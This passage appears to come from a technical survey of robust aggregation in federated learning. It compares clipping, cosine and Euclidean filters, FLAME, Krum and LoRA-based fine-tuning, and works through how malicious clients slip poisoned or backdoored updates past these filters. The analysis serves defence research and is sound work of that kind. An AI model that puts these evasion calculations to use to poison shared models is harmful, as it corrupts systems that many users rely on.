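A single long update can raise the mean length as far as the attacker likes. In the ten-client example, the mean length is 10.9, so clipping to the mean would still leave the attacker's update 10.9 times as long as the honest ones. Clipping to the median length, which is 1, would reduce it to the same length as the honest ones.

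If fewer than half the clients are malicious, the median update length lies between the shortest and longest honest lengths. The median could exceed every honest length only if at least half of the updates were longer than all the honest ones, and there aren't enough malicious clients for that. For the same reason, it can't fall below every honest length.

Li and colleagues conclude that malicious clients can't control the median, but they can move it within the honest range. Suppose six honest updates have lengths 1 to 6, with a median of 3.5, and there are four attackers. If the attackers send very long updates, the median of all ten rises to 5.5. If they send updates of almost zero length, it falls to 1.5, and the server shortens most of the honest updates, which slows training. FLAME adds noise in proportion to τ, so raising the median also makes the server add more noise.

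FLAME computes the median length of all n updates, including those its filter rejected. Nguyen and colleagues do this because the filter may have removed honest clients. If the filter kept all four attackers but only two of the six honest clients, the attackers could set the median length of the accepted updates to any value.

ClippedClustering's median responds more slowly because it covers the whole of training. Nguyen and colleagues found that honest updates got shorter over time on all three of their datasets. If lengths halve every 100 rounds, then after 600 rounds the median length is roughly that of round 300, which is eight times the current honest length. An attacker could send updates of that length without being clipped, whereas FLAME's bound would already have fallen.

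Neither argument holds if the server selects mostly malicious clients for a round. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) tests this case with a simple classifier. Whenever malicious clients are in the majority, each sends the difference between the initial model and the current one, which would undo all training so far. None of the robust aggregation rules tested withstood this attack without clipping. Clipping helps because it limits how much progress one bad round can undo, but the bound can't be the median update length from that round, since the attackers would control it.

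### What clipping costs

Clipping can change the direction of the average of the honest updates. The updates (3, 0) and (0, 1) have an average of (1.5, 0.5), which is 18° from the first axis. Clipping both to length 1 gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which is 45° from it.

Over many rounds, clipping can change the model that training produces. Suppose the model has one parameter, whose best values for three clients are 0, 0 and 9, and each client sends the difference between its best value and the current one. With plain averaging, the model settles at 3. If the server clips updates to the median length, the third client's update is never longer than the other two, and the model settles at 0. With non-IID data, clipping can therefore suppress a client with unusual data even if the angular filter accepts its update.

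*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) reports a drawback of this kind in a test with 20 honest clients and no attackers. Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, the clipping method studied in *Theoretical Foundations*, had the lowest accuracy and the highest loss on both IID and non-IID data. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* attributes this to bias from clipping and says the bound must be chosen with particular care, which here meant an extra search over the values 1, 10 and 100. Byz-VR-MARINA-PP clips differences between successive momentum vectors, which are running averages of gradients, so the result may not fully apply to clipping whole updates.

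### Li and colleagues' comparison with and without clipping

Li and colleagues tested clustering by cosine distance with and without clipping. They simulated 20 clients, five of them malicious, and trained a two-layer network on MNIST and a small transformer on CIFAR-10. They split the images among clients either at random (IID) or so unevenly within each class that some clients had no examples of some classes (non-IID). They also compared two training methods. In FedSGD, each client sends one gradient per round for 6,000 rounds. In FedAvg, each client takes 50 training steps before sending its update, and training lasts 600 rounds.

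One of their attacks was inner product manipulation, which uses the reversed honest mean, −εm. With 15 honest clients and five attackers, plain averaging moves the model by

((15 − 5ε)/20) m

For ε = 0.5, this is 0.625m, a shorter step in the right direction. The direction reverses when ε exceeds 3, and for ε = 100 the result is −24.25m. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that models trained with FedAvg classified correctly. Guessing would give 10%.

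| Rule | IID, no attack | IID, ε = 0.5 | IID, ε = 100 | Non-IID, no attack | Non-IID, ε = 0.5 | Non-IID, ε = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 80.2 | 76.2 | 10.0 | 63.4 | 56.9 | 10.0 |
| Krum | 72.0 | 54.5 | 72.3 | 27.1 | 10.0 | 21.5 |
| Centred clipping | 80.0 | 77.8 | 10.0 | 63.4 | 57.0 | 10.0 |
| Cosine clustering | 80.2 | 77.7 | 10.0 | 61.5 | 57.4 | 10.0 |
| Clipped cosine clustering | 79.7 | 78.8 | 78.4 | 62.5 | 53.3 | 31.2 |

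With IID data, Krum withstood the long malicious updates (ε = 100), but the short ones (ε = 0.5) lowered its accuracy by 17.5 percentage points. Cosine clustering lost little accuracy under the short updates but failed completely under the long ones, with an accuracy of 10.0%. Adding clipping raised this to 78.4%, close to its accuracy without an attack.

At ε = 0.5, cosine clustering reached 77.7% accuracy, but the plain mean, which doesn't try to detect attackers, reached 76.2%, so the clustering result doesn't prove that it detected them. Li and colleagues give only one accuracy figure per setting, with no measure of spread, so the 1.5-point gap may be due to chance.

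Clipping helped less with non-IID data. At ε = 100, clipped clustering was still the most accurate rule in the study, but its accuracy was half what it reached without an attack. At ε = 0.5, it was less accurate than the plain mean. On non-IID MNIST, where the task is easier, its accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 81.1% at ε = 100, while unclipped clustering reached 11.4%.

Clipping also coincided with worse results against some other attacks. With FedAvg on IID CIFAR-10, clipped clustering scored 63.1% under label flipping, compared with 75.6% for unclipped clustering and 69.5% for the plain mean. With FedSGD on the same data, clipped clustering scored 10.0% and unclipped clustering 77.5% under A Little Is Enough, an attack that hides changes within the normal spread of each coordinate. Clipping doesn't change angles, so both versions would group the same set of updates in the same way. The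 two models must have become different during training, but Li and colleagues don't explain why the clipped one did so much worse.

*ProDiGy* (2025) uses the same attack but doesn't repeat this comparison. It tests ε = 0.1 and ε = 100 on CIFAR-10 and handwriting data, with 10 to 100 clients, 10% to 30% of them malicious. It combines the competing robust rules with an extra processing step before aggregation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of clipping.

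### Why cosine clustering may have failed at ε = 100

Li and colleagues attribute the failure at ε = 100 to the size of the malicious updates. Their size explains why they did so much damage once averaged, but not why the filter accepted them. All five pointed directly opposite the honest mean, so clustering by angle should have put them in a separate, smaller group.

The filter ignores length, so it would form the same groups whether the malicious updates were −0.5m or −100m. The strong attack affected accuracy, which it couldn't have done if the filter had excluded the attackers in every round. Assuming that the software worked as described, the filter must have accepted malicious updates in at least one round.

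Ordinary disagreement among honest clients doesn't easily explain this. If the 15 honest updates have equal length and every pair has cosine ρ, each has cosine √((1 + 14ρ)/15) with their mean. Even when ρ = 0, that cosine is 0.26, so the malicious updates are at cosine distance 1.26 from each honest update, while honest updates are at distance 1 from one another. The clustering would then merge all the honest updates before joining any of them to a malicious one.

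Honest updates should have been easy to group in this test. Li and colleagues found that the directions of honest updates were almost identical with FedAvg and IID data, but varied widely with FedSGD, where many pairs had negative cosines. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* instead found lower similarity when clients trained for several steps. Its clients held different kinds of data, which may explain the difference.

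A plausible explanation is that the filter failed only occasionally but the damage was permanent. I infer this because Li and colleagues report accuracy but not which updates the filter accepted. In an unusual round, a few honest outliers might form the smaller group, leaving the attackers in the larger one. The model would then still take a shorter step in roughly the right direction at ε = 0.5, but at ε = 100 it would move the length of about 24 honest steps the wrong way. If this happened in 0.5% of rounds, the chance of at least one failure in 600 rounds would be 95%.

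After a step that large, honest updates might no longer agree, in which case the filter couldn't help the model recover. The MNIST results are consistent with such a collapse. At ε = 100, cosine clustering ended at either 10.32% or 11.35% accuracy, exactly the shares of 2s and 1s among the test images. Each final model therefore seems to have given the same answer for every image.

If this explanation is right, clipping may have worked by limiting the damage from the filter's mistakes. If the honest updates agree closely and the server clips the five malicious ones to the same length, accepting all 20 still gives an average of (15 − 5)/20, or half the honest step, in the right direction. Li and colleagues didn't test plain averaging of clipped updates, so the 78.4% doesn't show how much the angular filter contributed. Clipping alone would fail under the equal-cosine assumption if ρ were below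 about 0.05, because the average would reverse. This is more likely with non-IID data.

Centred clipping also failed at ε = 100, although it is meant to limit long updates. If all honest updates are identical and the malicious ones are far away in the opposite direction, v settles at a distance of fτ/(n − f) from the honest updates. With five attackers among 20 clients, this distance is τ/3, so the result reverses direction only if τ is more than three times the honest length. With one attacker, τ would have to be more than 19 times the honest length. Li and colleagues found centred clipping vulnerable even to a single attacker, which suggests that their bound τ was much too high for the updates in these tests.

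### Whether clipping makes the two distances equivalent

García-Márquez and colleagues clip updates to the median length and then replace Euclidean distance with cosine distance. In Corollary 1, they claim that rules such as Krum keep their proven resistance to malicious clients after this change, even when the server applies them to each layer separately. The proof relies on both distances ranking vectors of equal length in the same order. They describe clipped updates as similar to such vectors.

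Cosine and Euclidean distance give the same ranking when all updates have equal length, but clipping only shortens updates longer than the bound τ. If τ is the median update length, up to half of the updates can remain shorter than τ.

Three updates are enough for a counterexample. Let a = (1, 0) and b = (0.1, 0), and let c have length 5 and point 40° away from both. The median length is 1, so clipping shortens c to length 1 and leaves a and b unchanged. These are the distances from a after clipping:

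| Update | Euclidean distance from a | Cosine distance from a |
|---|---|---|
| b | 0.90 | 0 |
| c | 0.68 | 0.23 |

c is closer to a by Euclidean distance, but b is closer by cosine distance. Normalising would remove the disagreement by lengthening b to (1, 0).

The difference can also change which update Krum selects. In the earlier case, nine honest updates have length 1 and pairwise cosines of 0.1, and one attacker sends −0.5m. The malicious update has length 0.22, below the median of 1, so clipping changes nothing, and Krum still selects it when using squared Euclidean distances. With cosine distances, the malicious update scores 10.13 and each honest update scores 6.3, so Krum selects an honest one.

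If the lengths are nearly equal, the rankings can differ only in close cases. Suppose all lengths are between 0.9τ and τ. By the length-and-angle identity, a pair with cosine distance c_1 is then also closer by Euclidean distance than a pair with cosine distance c_2 whenever

2c_1 + 0.01 < 1.62c_2

For c_1 = 0.1, this holds if c_2 is greater than about 0.13. But median clipping limits only the longest updates, and an attacker can make an update as short as it likes.

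The claim of equivalence also conflicts with García-Márquez and colleagues' explanation for their results. They expect cosine distance to work better because updates are sparse in a high-dimensional space. But if both distances gave Krum the same ranking after clipping, Krum would choose the same update with either, and any improvement would have to come from clipping rather than from cosine distance.

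If the updates were normalised first, Krum would make the same choice with either distance, but this would not be enough to prove the corollary. The original guarantee concerns the average of the honest updates as the clients sent them, and clipping and normalisation can each change that average. A complete proof would also have to account for this change.

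## Whole models, updates or layers: which vector to compare

Cosine distance ignores the length of the vectors that the server compares, but the server may compare whole models instead of updates. If it does, a client that multiplies its update u_i by ten changes the direction of its whole model, W_i = G + u_i, because the global model G stays the same. A client can also change the direction of the update itself by enlarging one layer and not the others. When clients fine-tune a language model, they may send two small matrices for each layer, which the server can compare directly or multiply together first.

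### What FLAME compares

Nguyen and colleagues say that FLAME's filter compares updates, but they call both W_i and W_i − G an update, so the word doesn't show which vector they mean. As printed, their formula and the filtering step of their Algorithm 1 both use the whole models W_i, while the clipping step subtracts G and so clips the updates.

Later descriptions of FLAME use the differences from G, as in the hardware version by Li, Rieger and colleagues. Three of that version's five authors had also worked on FLAME, so they may have meant updates from the start. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes FLAME as clustering the clients' gradients. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (Krauß and Dmitrienko, 2023) describes FLAME's measure as the cosine distance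 between updates and reports that FLAME failed to stop several backdoors. If Krauß and Dmitrienko implemented it that way, they tested a different filter from the one in Algorithm 1.

### Why whole-model cosine distance behaves like Euclidean distance

Suppose u and v are two updates that are short compared with G. The part of u that lies along G makes the model longer or shorter but doesn't turn it. Let P be the operation that removes this part. Dividing the model G + u by its length then gives approximately

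(G + Pu) / ||G||

The same holds for G + v, so the two unit-length models differ by about P(u − v)/||G||. For unit vectors, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, which gives

cosine distance between G + u and G + v ≈ ||P(u − v)||² / (2||G||²)

For short updates, whole-model cosine distance is approximately the squared Euclidean distance between the updates, ignoring their difference along G, divided by a number that is the same for every pair. It therefore ranks short updates much as Euclidean distance does, and it changes when an update is scaled.

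Suppose the global model is G = (100, 0) and a client's update is u = (0, 1), so the client returns the model G + u = (100, 1). A client with update 10u returns (100, 10), and one with update −u returns (100, −1). The cosine distance from G + u is 0.0040 for the model with the enlarged update and 0.0002 for the model with the reversed one, so the reversed update is about 20 times closer by this measure. The squared Euclidean distances from u to the two updates are 81 and 4, almost the same ratio. The cosine distance from u is 0 for 10u and 2 for −u.

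The next table repeats the calculation for other lengths of G. A length of 0 is the same as comparing the updates directly.

| Length of G | Cosine distance from G + u to G + 10u | Cosine distance from G + u to G − u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.226 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.226 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.0040 | 0.0002 |

In this example, the reversed update starts to look closer than the enlarged one once G is about twice as long as u.

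### What this changes for a filter

Comparing whole models instead of updates makes enlarged updates easier to catch and short reversed ones harder to catch. In the earlier example, with honest updates of length r and a reversed update of −0.5m, the cosine distance between updates was 1.32 from the attacker to each honest client and 0.90 between honest clients. If G is 100r long and at right angles to all the updates, the cosine distance between whole models is 0.00006 from the attacker to each honest client and 0.00009 between honest clients. A filter that looks for a dense majority would reject the attacker when comparing updates, but could place it at the centre of the majority when comparing whole models.

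The order of clipping and filtering also matters if the server compares models, though not if it compares updates. Yang and colleagues describe FLAME as clipping before it filters, the reverse of Algorithm 1. In the example, clipping 10u to length 1 first reduces the cosine distance between models from 0.0040 to 0, so the filter can no longer detect that the client enlarged its update.

A fixed threshold on cosine distance must be smaller for whole models than for updates. If no update is longer than a tenth of G, the cosine distance between two models can't exceed 0.02, so a threshold of 0.05 would accept everyone. Rounding can also be a problem, because neural-network software often stores numbers to about seven significant digits. If updates are 10,000 times shorter than G, typical cosine distances between whole models are around 10⁻⁸, which is smaller than the rounding error.

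Whole-model cosine distance is still invariant to scaling, but only when the client scales its whole model. A client that multiplies (100, 1) by ten sends (1000, 10), which is at cosine distance 0 from the honest models. Its update is (900, 10). If nine other clients return (100, 1), the average is (190, 1.9), so the global model nearly doubles in length. FLAME's clipping would limit this because it depends on each model's distance from G.

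Lesaignoux and colleagues also compare whole models. Their reference is the sum of all clients' weights, which points in the same direction as the average model. So when updates are short compared with G, a client's score depends mostly on the Euclidean distance between its update and the average update.

A server that compares only angles has to subtract the global model G from each client's model first. This takes one subtraction per parameter for each client, far less computation than comparing every pair of clients.

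### Distance from the global model

Krauß and Dmitrienko's defence, MESAS, combines several measures, including the cosine distance between each client's model and G. Scaling an update changes this distance, which they count as an advantage because an attacker who enlarges its update becomes easier to notice.

With v = 0, the approximation becomes ||Pu||²/(2||G||²), so multiplying an update by γ multiplies the distance by about γ². In the example with G = (100, 0), the distance is 0.00005 for u and 0.0050 for 10u.

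However, the server learns little from this that it couldn't learn from the update's length. With many parameters, an update in an unrelated direction is almost at right angles to G, so the distance depends only on the update's length. An attacker that scales its update to an ordinary length will usually return both measurements to ordinary values.

The distance from G also can't distinguish an update from its reverse when the update is at right angles to G. In the example, (100, 1) and (100, −1) are equally far from (100, 0). Krauß and Dmitrienko note that two quite different models can have the same angle to G, and they also count how many parameters each client increased.

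Their printed formula doesn't match this account. It applies the cosine function to a single vector, the difference between the client's model and G, but a cosine needs two. If the server compared this difference with any fixed vector, scaling the update would leave the cosine unchanged, contrary to what they say about it. They more likely meant what they explain in words, which is to compare the client's model with G.

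### How one layer can dominate

Subtracting G doesn't give every part of the network an equal say. Let u_l be the part of update u that belongs to layer l. The squared Euclidean distance is a sum over layers:

||u − v||² = Σ_l ||u_l − v_l||²

The cosine is also a sum over layers, in which each layer's own cosine has a weight:

cos(u, v) = Σ_l ( ||u_l|| ||v_l|| / (||u|| ||v||) ) cos(u_l, v_l)

In both sums, the layers with the longest updates count most. A layer can have a long update because it has many parameters or because its parameters change a lot.

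In the small image-recognition network that García-Márquez and colleagues used in their tests, the first dense layer, which connects every input to every output, has 1.6 million parameters. The first convolutional layer, which scans the image for small patterns, has about 600. If all parameters change by similar amounts and we ignore the other layers, the convolutional layer has a weight of about 0.04% in the cosine. If a client reversed its update to that layer, its cosine distance from an otherwise identical client would be only 0.00075. Compared on that layer alone, the two clients would be at the maximum distance of 2.

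An attacker can also change how much each layer counts toward the cosine by scaling a single layer, which cosine distance doesn't ignore as it does a scaling of the whole update. Suppose an honest update has two layers of length 1, and the attacker copies one and reverses the other. The two layers' contributions cancel, so the cosine is 0. If the attacker then multiplies the copied layer by 10, the cosine rises to 0.63, although the other layer is still reversed.

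Comparing only one layer leaves the others unchecked. Krauß and Dmitrienko tested FoolsGold comparing only the last layer of an image-recognition network, which they trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. Nine of the clients were malicious, and 30% of each attacker's data was poisoned. FoolsGold kept the backdoor's success rate to 1.85%. The attackers then trained a benign model, copied its last layer into a new model and held that layer fixed while they trained the backdoor into the rest. The success rate rose to 63.54%, the same as without any defence.

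### Applying a rule to each layer

García-Márquez and colleagues respond by applying a rule such as Krum to each layer separately. The server splits every update into its layers, runs Krum once on all the clients' first layers, once on their second layers and so on, and joins the selected layers into one update. This update may contain one client's first layer and another's second, in which case no client trained it as a whole. They combine this method with their version of Krum that uses cosine distance and median clipping.

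They prove that the joined update keeps Krum's guarantee about the angle to the true gradient, with the limit set by the worst layer. They argue that this limit can be stricter than the one for the whole update, because Krum's limit grows with the square root of the number of parameters, and each layer has fewer parameters than the whole model.

This argument leaves out the length of the gradient. Krum's limit depends on the ratio of honest updates' typical deviation from the gradient to the gradient's length. A layer has fewer parameters than the whole model, but its part of the gradient is also shorter. The squared ratio for the whole update is a weighted average of the squared ratios for the layers, so at least one layer has a ratio as high as the whole update's, or higher.

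Suppose the typical deviation is 1 in each of two layers, and the gradient has length 10 in the first layer and 2 in the second. The ratio of deviation to gradient length is 14% for the whole update, 10% for the first layer and 50% for the second. Krum's guarantee for ten clients and one attacker has a limit of 21%, so it covers the whole update but not the second layer.

Running Krum separately on each layer also gives attackers more chances to have a malicious update chosen. If Krum chose a malicious client's update 1% of the time, independently in each of 50 layers, about 40% of rounds would include at least one. But each mistake would affect only one layer, whereas a mistake by ordinary Krum applies a malicious client's entire update.

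### What the layerwise tests found

García-Márquez and colleagues tested each change separately and then combined them. They used a pretrained EfficientNet-B0 for CIFAR-10 and CelebA-S, a set of celebrity photographs that the model classifies as smiling or not. In the non-IID version of CelebA-S, each of 1,800 clients holds the photographs of one person. For EMNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, they used the small network with the large dense layer.

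The table shows the average accuracy in percent over the last ten rounds. In each cell, the first number is the accuracy without an attack, and the second is the accuracy under label flipping, in which malicious clients give some of their images random labels.

| Data | Krum | Krum by layer | Krum with cosine and clipping | Krum by layer with cosine and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.4 / 83.6 | 86.5 / 86.0 | 83.6 / 83.8 | 87.1 / 84.6 |
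| CelebA-S, IID | 91.3 / 91.4 | 92.0 / 91.7 | 91.2 / 91.1 | 91.7 / 92.0 |
| CelebA-S, non-IID | 72.4 / 72.3 | 71.2 / 84.1 | 87.0 / 85.7 | 88.5 / 88.7 |
| EMNIST, IID | 98.4 / 98.2 | 98.7 / 98.7 | 98.9 / 98.9 | 98.9 / 98.8 |
| EMNIST, non-IID | 89.9 / 90.3 | 92.3 / 92.7 | 93.6 / 93.2 | 93.5 / 93.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.2 / 84.9 | 87.0 / 86.5 | 87.8 / 87.4 | 87.9 / 87.0 |

The combination beat ordinary Krum on every dataset, with and without the attack. It also improved two related rules, GeoMed and Bulyan, in every test, for a total of 36 comparisons across the three rules. GeoMed picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to the others, and the version of Bulyan used in these tests averages the five updates with the best Krum scores.

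Each change on its own gave less consistent results. Without an attack, cosine distance with clipping raised Krum's accuracy on non-IID CelebA-S from 72.4% to 87.0%, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 84.4% to 83.6%. Choosing by layer helped on CIFAR-10 but not on non-IID CelebA-S. García-Márquez and colleagues attribute these differences to the networks' architectures. EfficientNet-B0 spreads its parameters over many layers, so splitting it by layer produces much smaller vectors to compare. The small network's dense layer is still very large after the split, and cosine distance with clipping did better than splitting on that network.

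The large gain on non-IID CelebA-S may reflect that one baseline more than cosine distance. Unmodified GeoMed reached 87.1% on the same data, and cosine distance with clipping lowered this to 85.6%. Krum by layer scored 71.2% without an attack and 84.1% under attack. An attack is unlikely to have improved the model by 13 points, so results on this dataset probably vary a lot between runs.

No variant combines clipping with Euclidean distance, so these tests also can't separate the effect of cosine distance from that of clipping. This matters most for Bulyan on CIFAR-10, where choosing by layer left accuracy at 82.8%, while cosine distance with clipping raised it to 94.6%. The gain could come from choosing better updates or from shortening the chosen ones before averaging them. Clipping is a plausible cause because EfficientNet-B0 is sensitive to very long updates.

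The results under label flipping are weak evidence that the new methods resist attacks better. The attack changed ordinary Krum's accuracy by less than one point on every dataset, so there was little damage for the new methods to prevent. Most of the improvement also appeared without an attack. García-Márquez and colleagues also describe how attackers can enlarge their updates by a factor of n, but they identify the attack in these results only as label flipping, so it is unclear whether the malicious updates were enlarged.

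### Low-rank updates to language models

Language models have so many parameters that clients often fine-tune them with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Each client leaves the original weight matrix of a layer unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change:

ΔW = BA

If the original matrix is d × k, the factor B is d × r and the factor A is r × k, where r is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 8, the two factors together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

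Many pairs of factors give the same change. For any number c other than zero,

(cB)(A/c) = BA

A server that compares the stored factors can therefore find a large distance between two clients that propose the same change to the model. It can also find a small distance between clients that propose opposite changes. The simplest case has one number in each factor. Suppose an honest client sends B = 2 and A = 3:

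| Factors (B, A) | Product | Euclidean distance between factors | Cosine distance between factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| (20, 0.3) | 6 | 18.2 | 0.43 |
| (−2, −3) | 6 | 7.2 | 2 |
| (−0.3, 20) | −6 | 17.2 | 0.18 |

The last client proposes the opposite change, but by both measures its factors are closer to the honest ones than (20, 0.3), which proposes the same change as the honest factors. The factors (−2, −3) also have the same effect on the model as the honest ones, yet their cosine distance from them is the maximum possible. Honest clients start each round from the same factors, so their factors may stay comparable in practice, but an attacker can choose c freely.

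Comparing the products removes this ambiguity. In *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) multiply B and A for each layer, flatten the products and join them into one vector. They then subtract the corresponding global vector from the previous round, so the defences they describe compare changes rather than whole fine-tuned models. These defences measure the Euclidean distance between each client's change and the combined change, and the cosine similarity between pairs of clients' changes. The layers with the largest changes still dominate, as they do in any joined vector.

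The server doesn't have to build the large products to compare them. The inner product of B_1A_1 and B_2A_2 is

Σ_ij (B_1ᵀB_2)_ij (A_1A_2ᵀ)_ij

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Both matrices in this sum have only r rows and r columns. In the example with 4,096 rows and columns and r = 8, this takes about 524,000 multiplications, whereas building just one of the products takes 134 million. To compare changes since the previous round, the server expands the differences into four such inner products.

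The server also has to average the same quantity it compares. Suppose nine clients send the factors (2, 3) and an attacker sends (2000, 0.003). All ten products are 6, so the server can't detect the attack by comparing products. If it then averages the factors separately, it gets 201.8 and 2.7, whose product is about 545. Averaging the products instead gives 6. However, the average of ten products with r = 8 can need factors with r = 80 to represent it exactly, so the server has to send either larger factors or an approximation back to the clients.

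## When the angle fails to separate honest from malicious updates

A cosine filter limits an update's direction and clipping limits its length, but an attacker can still send any update within both limits. The server can't make the permitted angle very small, because honest updates also differ in direction and a narrow limit would reject them too.

### How far an update can pull within the permitted angle

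Suppose a server accepts every update within an angle φ of the majority's direction and clips it to length τ. An update of length τ at the edge of this range has a component of τ cos φ along the majority's direction and τ sin φ perpendicular to it. For φ = 60°, each malicious client can pull sideways by up to 0.87τ. If a quarter of the clients are malicious and all pull the same way, they move the average sideways by about 0.22τ in every round. If the honest updates all have length τ and point in the majority's direction, this turns the average by 13.9°.

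The table shows the pull for other thresholds, again with a quarter of the clients malicious.

| Permitted cosine distance | Permitted angle | Pull per malicious client | Pull on the average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.1° | 0.14τ | 0.035τ |
| 0.05 | 18.2° | 0.31τ | 0.08τ |
| 0.20 | 36.9° | 0.60τ | 0.15τ |
| 0.50 | 60° | 0.87τ | 0.22τ |
| 1.00 | 90° | τ | 0.25τ |

With a cosine distance threshold of 0.01, a client can still submit an update whose component perpendicular to the reference direction is about 14% of the maximum permitted length, τ. For a small threshold c, this component can reach about τ√(2c), so dividing the threshold by four only halves the maximum.

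A quarter is a large share of malicious clients for a network of phones. Li and colleagues describe a dispute about what share is realistic. Some researchers put it at around 0.01%, because taking over many real devices is expensive, while others reply that attackers can add fake clients instead. At 0.01%, the pull for φ = 60° is less than 0.0001τ per round.

Even a small pull matters if it has the same direction in every round. After 100 rounds, it adds up to 100 times its size in one round, about 22τ in the example, whereas honest clients' random deviations add up to only about ten times theirs because their direction changes each round.

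Honest clients may correct some of this. If the sideways shift makes the model fit their own data worse, their updates start to point back. In the example, the drift stops once the honest updates have turned back by 13.9°, because their correction then cancels the malicious pull. The model ends up 1.2τ from where it should be if honest training undoes 20% of the shift in each round, and 24τ away if it undoes only 1%. A backdoor may be closer to the 1% case, since honest clients have no examples with the attacker's trigger, so their training may do little to undo the change.

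### An adaptive attack on clipped clustering

When the server clusters updates, it doesn't set the permitted angle directly. Li and colleagues used this to design an attack on their own defence, ClippedClustering, which clips updates and keeps the larger of two groups. Their attacker knows the defence and all the honest updates. It calculates how similar the two groups would be if only honest clients took part, then turns its own updates as far as possible from the honest average while keeping them at least that similar to the centre of the larger group.

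The amount of disagreement among honest clients therefore determines the permitted angle. If the two honest groups have an average cosine of 0.5, the attacker can be up to 60° from the centre of the larger group. An average cosine of 0 allows up to 90°, and a negative average allows more.

The defence generally tolerated the attack better when honest updates were more similar. It did best when clients took many training steps per round on IID data, which gives the most similar honest updates, and the MNIST model converged at every malicious share tested. When clients sent single gradients computed on IID data, accuracy fell little with up to 15% of clients malicious, but the loss fluctuated or rose when more than 25% were malicious. With non-IID data, models trained on single gradients diverged at 15%, and those trained with many local steps failed to converge above 15%.

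Failing to converge didn't always lower accuracy. In one non-IID MNIST test, the loss rose to at least 100,000 while the model still classified 92% of images correctly. Accuracy depends only on whether the model ranks the right digit highest. With ten digits, the loss on a correctly classified image is at most 2.3, so nearly all the loss must have come from the other 8% of images, where the model was extremely confident in a wrong answer.

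### Small changes that barely turn an update

An attacker may need only a small part of the angle that a defense permits. Suppose the attacker takes an honest update of length 1 and adds a change of length 0.1 at right angles to it. This turns the update by only 5.7° and makes it 0.5% longer. The modified update is at a cosine distance of 0.005 and a Euclidean distance of 0.1 from the original. If the change is also at right angles to the other honest updates, a cosine of 0.9 with one of them falls to 0.896. Two honest updates with a cosine of 0.9 are already 26° apart, so neither measure would make this client stand out.

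Such a change may still carry a backdoor, because a model's behaviour doesn't have to change in proportion to the length of an update. McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025), in *Stealth by Conformity*, argue that small, well-placed changes to a deep network's parameters can have large effects. The change can also build up. If a quarter of clients repeat it every round and nothing counteracts it, the accumulated change reaches the length of a full update after 40 rounds.

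Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) claim more generally, in *Hammer and Anvil*, that any filter that still lets the model learn also accepts a backdoored update that deviates little enough from the honest ones. An accepted update may still fail, because a deviation small enough to pass a strict filter may be too weak to plant a lasting backdoor. The danger therefore depends on whether some deviations are both small enough to pass and large enough to do harm.

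### Hiding within honest variation

A Little Is Enough, an attack that Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg published in 2019, exploits the natural spread of honest updates. For each coordinate, the attacker estimates the honest clients' mean and standard deviation, then submits a value z standard deviations from the mean. Li and colleagues describe z as between 0 and 1, which keeps each value well within the honest range.

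The shift can matter a great deal if the spread among honest clients' updates is much larger than the size of their mean. Suppose 15 honest clients have a mean of 0.1 in some coordinate and a standard deviation of 1, and five malicious clients all send −0.4, half a standard deviation below the mean. Many honest clients send lower values than that, but the average of all 20 is −0.025, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction.

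The same calculation for whole updates shows why neither distance reveals the attack. As before, let every honest update have length r and every pair have cosine ρ. Assume also that the malicious shift is at right angles to the honest mean and unrelated to the clients' individual deviations. The squared Euclidean distance between a malicious update and an honest one is then

(1 + z²)(1 − ρ)r²

compared with 2(1 − ρ)r² between two honest updates. The cosine between a malicious update and an honest one is

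ρ / √(ρ + z²(1 − ρ))

compared with ρ between two honest updates. Whenever z is below 1, the malicious update is closer to the honest ones than they are to one another by both measures. For ρ = 0.1 and z = 0.5, the Euclidean distance is 1.06r instead of 1.34r, and the cosine distance is 0.82 instead of 0.90. The malicious part of the update has length 0.47r, which is longer than the honest mean at 0.32r.

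This attack depends on variation among honest updates, and tests by Li and colleagues support that. When clients sent single gradients computed on IID CIFAR-10 data, the attack reduced accuracy to chance level under six of nine aggregation rules, including plain averaging. When clients took 50 local steps before replying, accuracy stayed above 75% under all nine rules. The attack had almost no effect on MNIST, where gradients tend to vary less.

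Li and colleagues also varied the batch size for single gradients from 64 to 2,500 images. Several rules, including plain averaging, did better with larger batches. At 2,500, each client uses all its images at every step, so the only remaining variation comes from clients holding different images. Even then, only ClippedClustering reached an acceptable accuracy. Larger batches also require much more computation from clients.

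### FLAME's alignment test

FLAME's filter relies on a gap between malicious and honest updates, and Nguyen and colleagues tested whether attackers could close it. They used network traffic from household devices and 200 clients, 80 of them malicious. Each malicious client poisoned a random share of its data, between 5% and 20%, so that some malicious models lay close to the honest ones and others lay further away.

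| Defence | Backdoor success | Ordinary accuracy | Malicious share of rejected updates | Honest share of accepted updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 100% | 92.0% | 0% | 33.0% |
| Filter, clipping and noise | 0% | 100% | 5.7% | 33.3% |

These shares imply that FLAME's filter, used alone, accepted all 80 malicious updates and only about 40 of the 120 honest ones. This raised the malicious share from 40% of all updates to 67% of those averaged, which is worse than accepting every update. This probably happened because HDBSCAN selects a dense group containing a majority of the updates. The malicious updates probably made up most of that group, with enough honest updates nearby to reach a majority.

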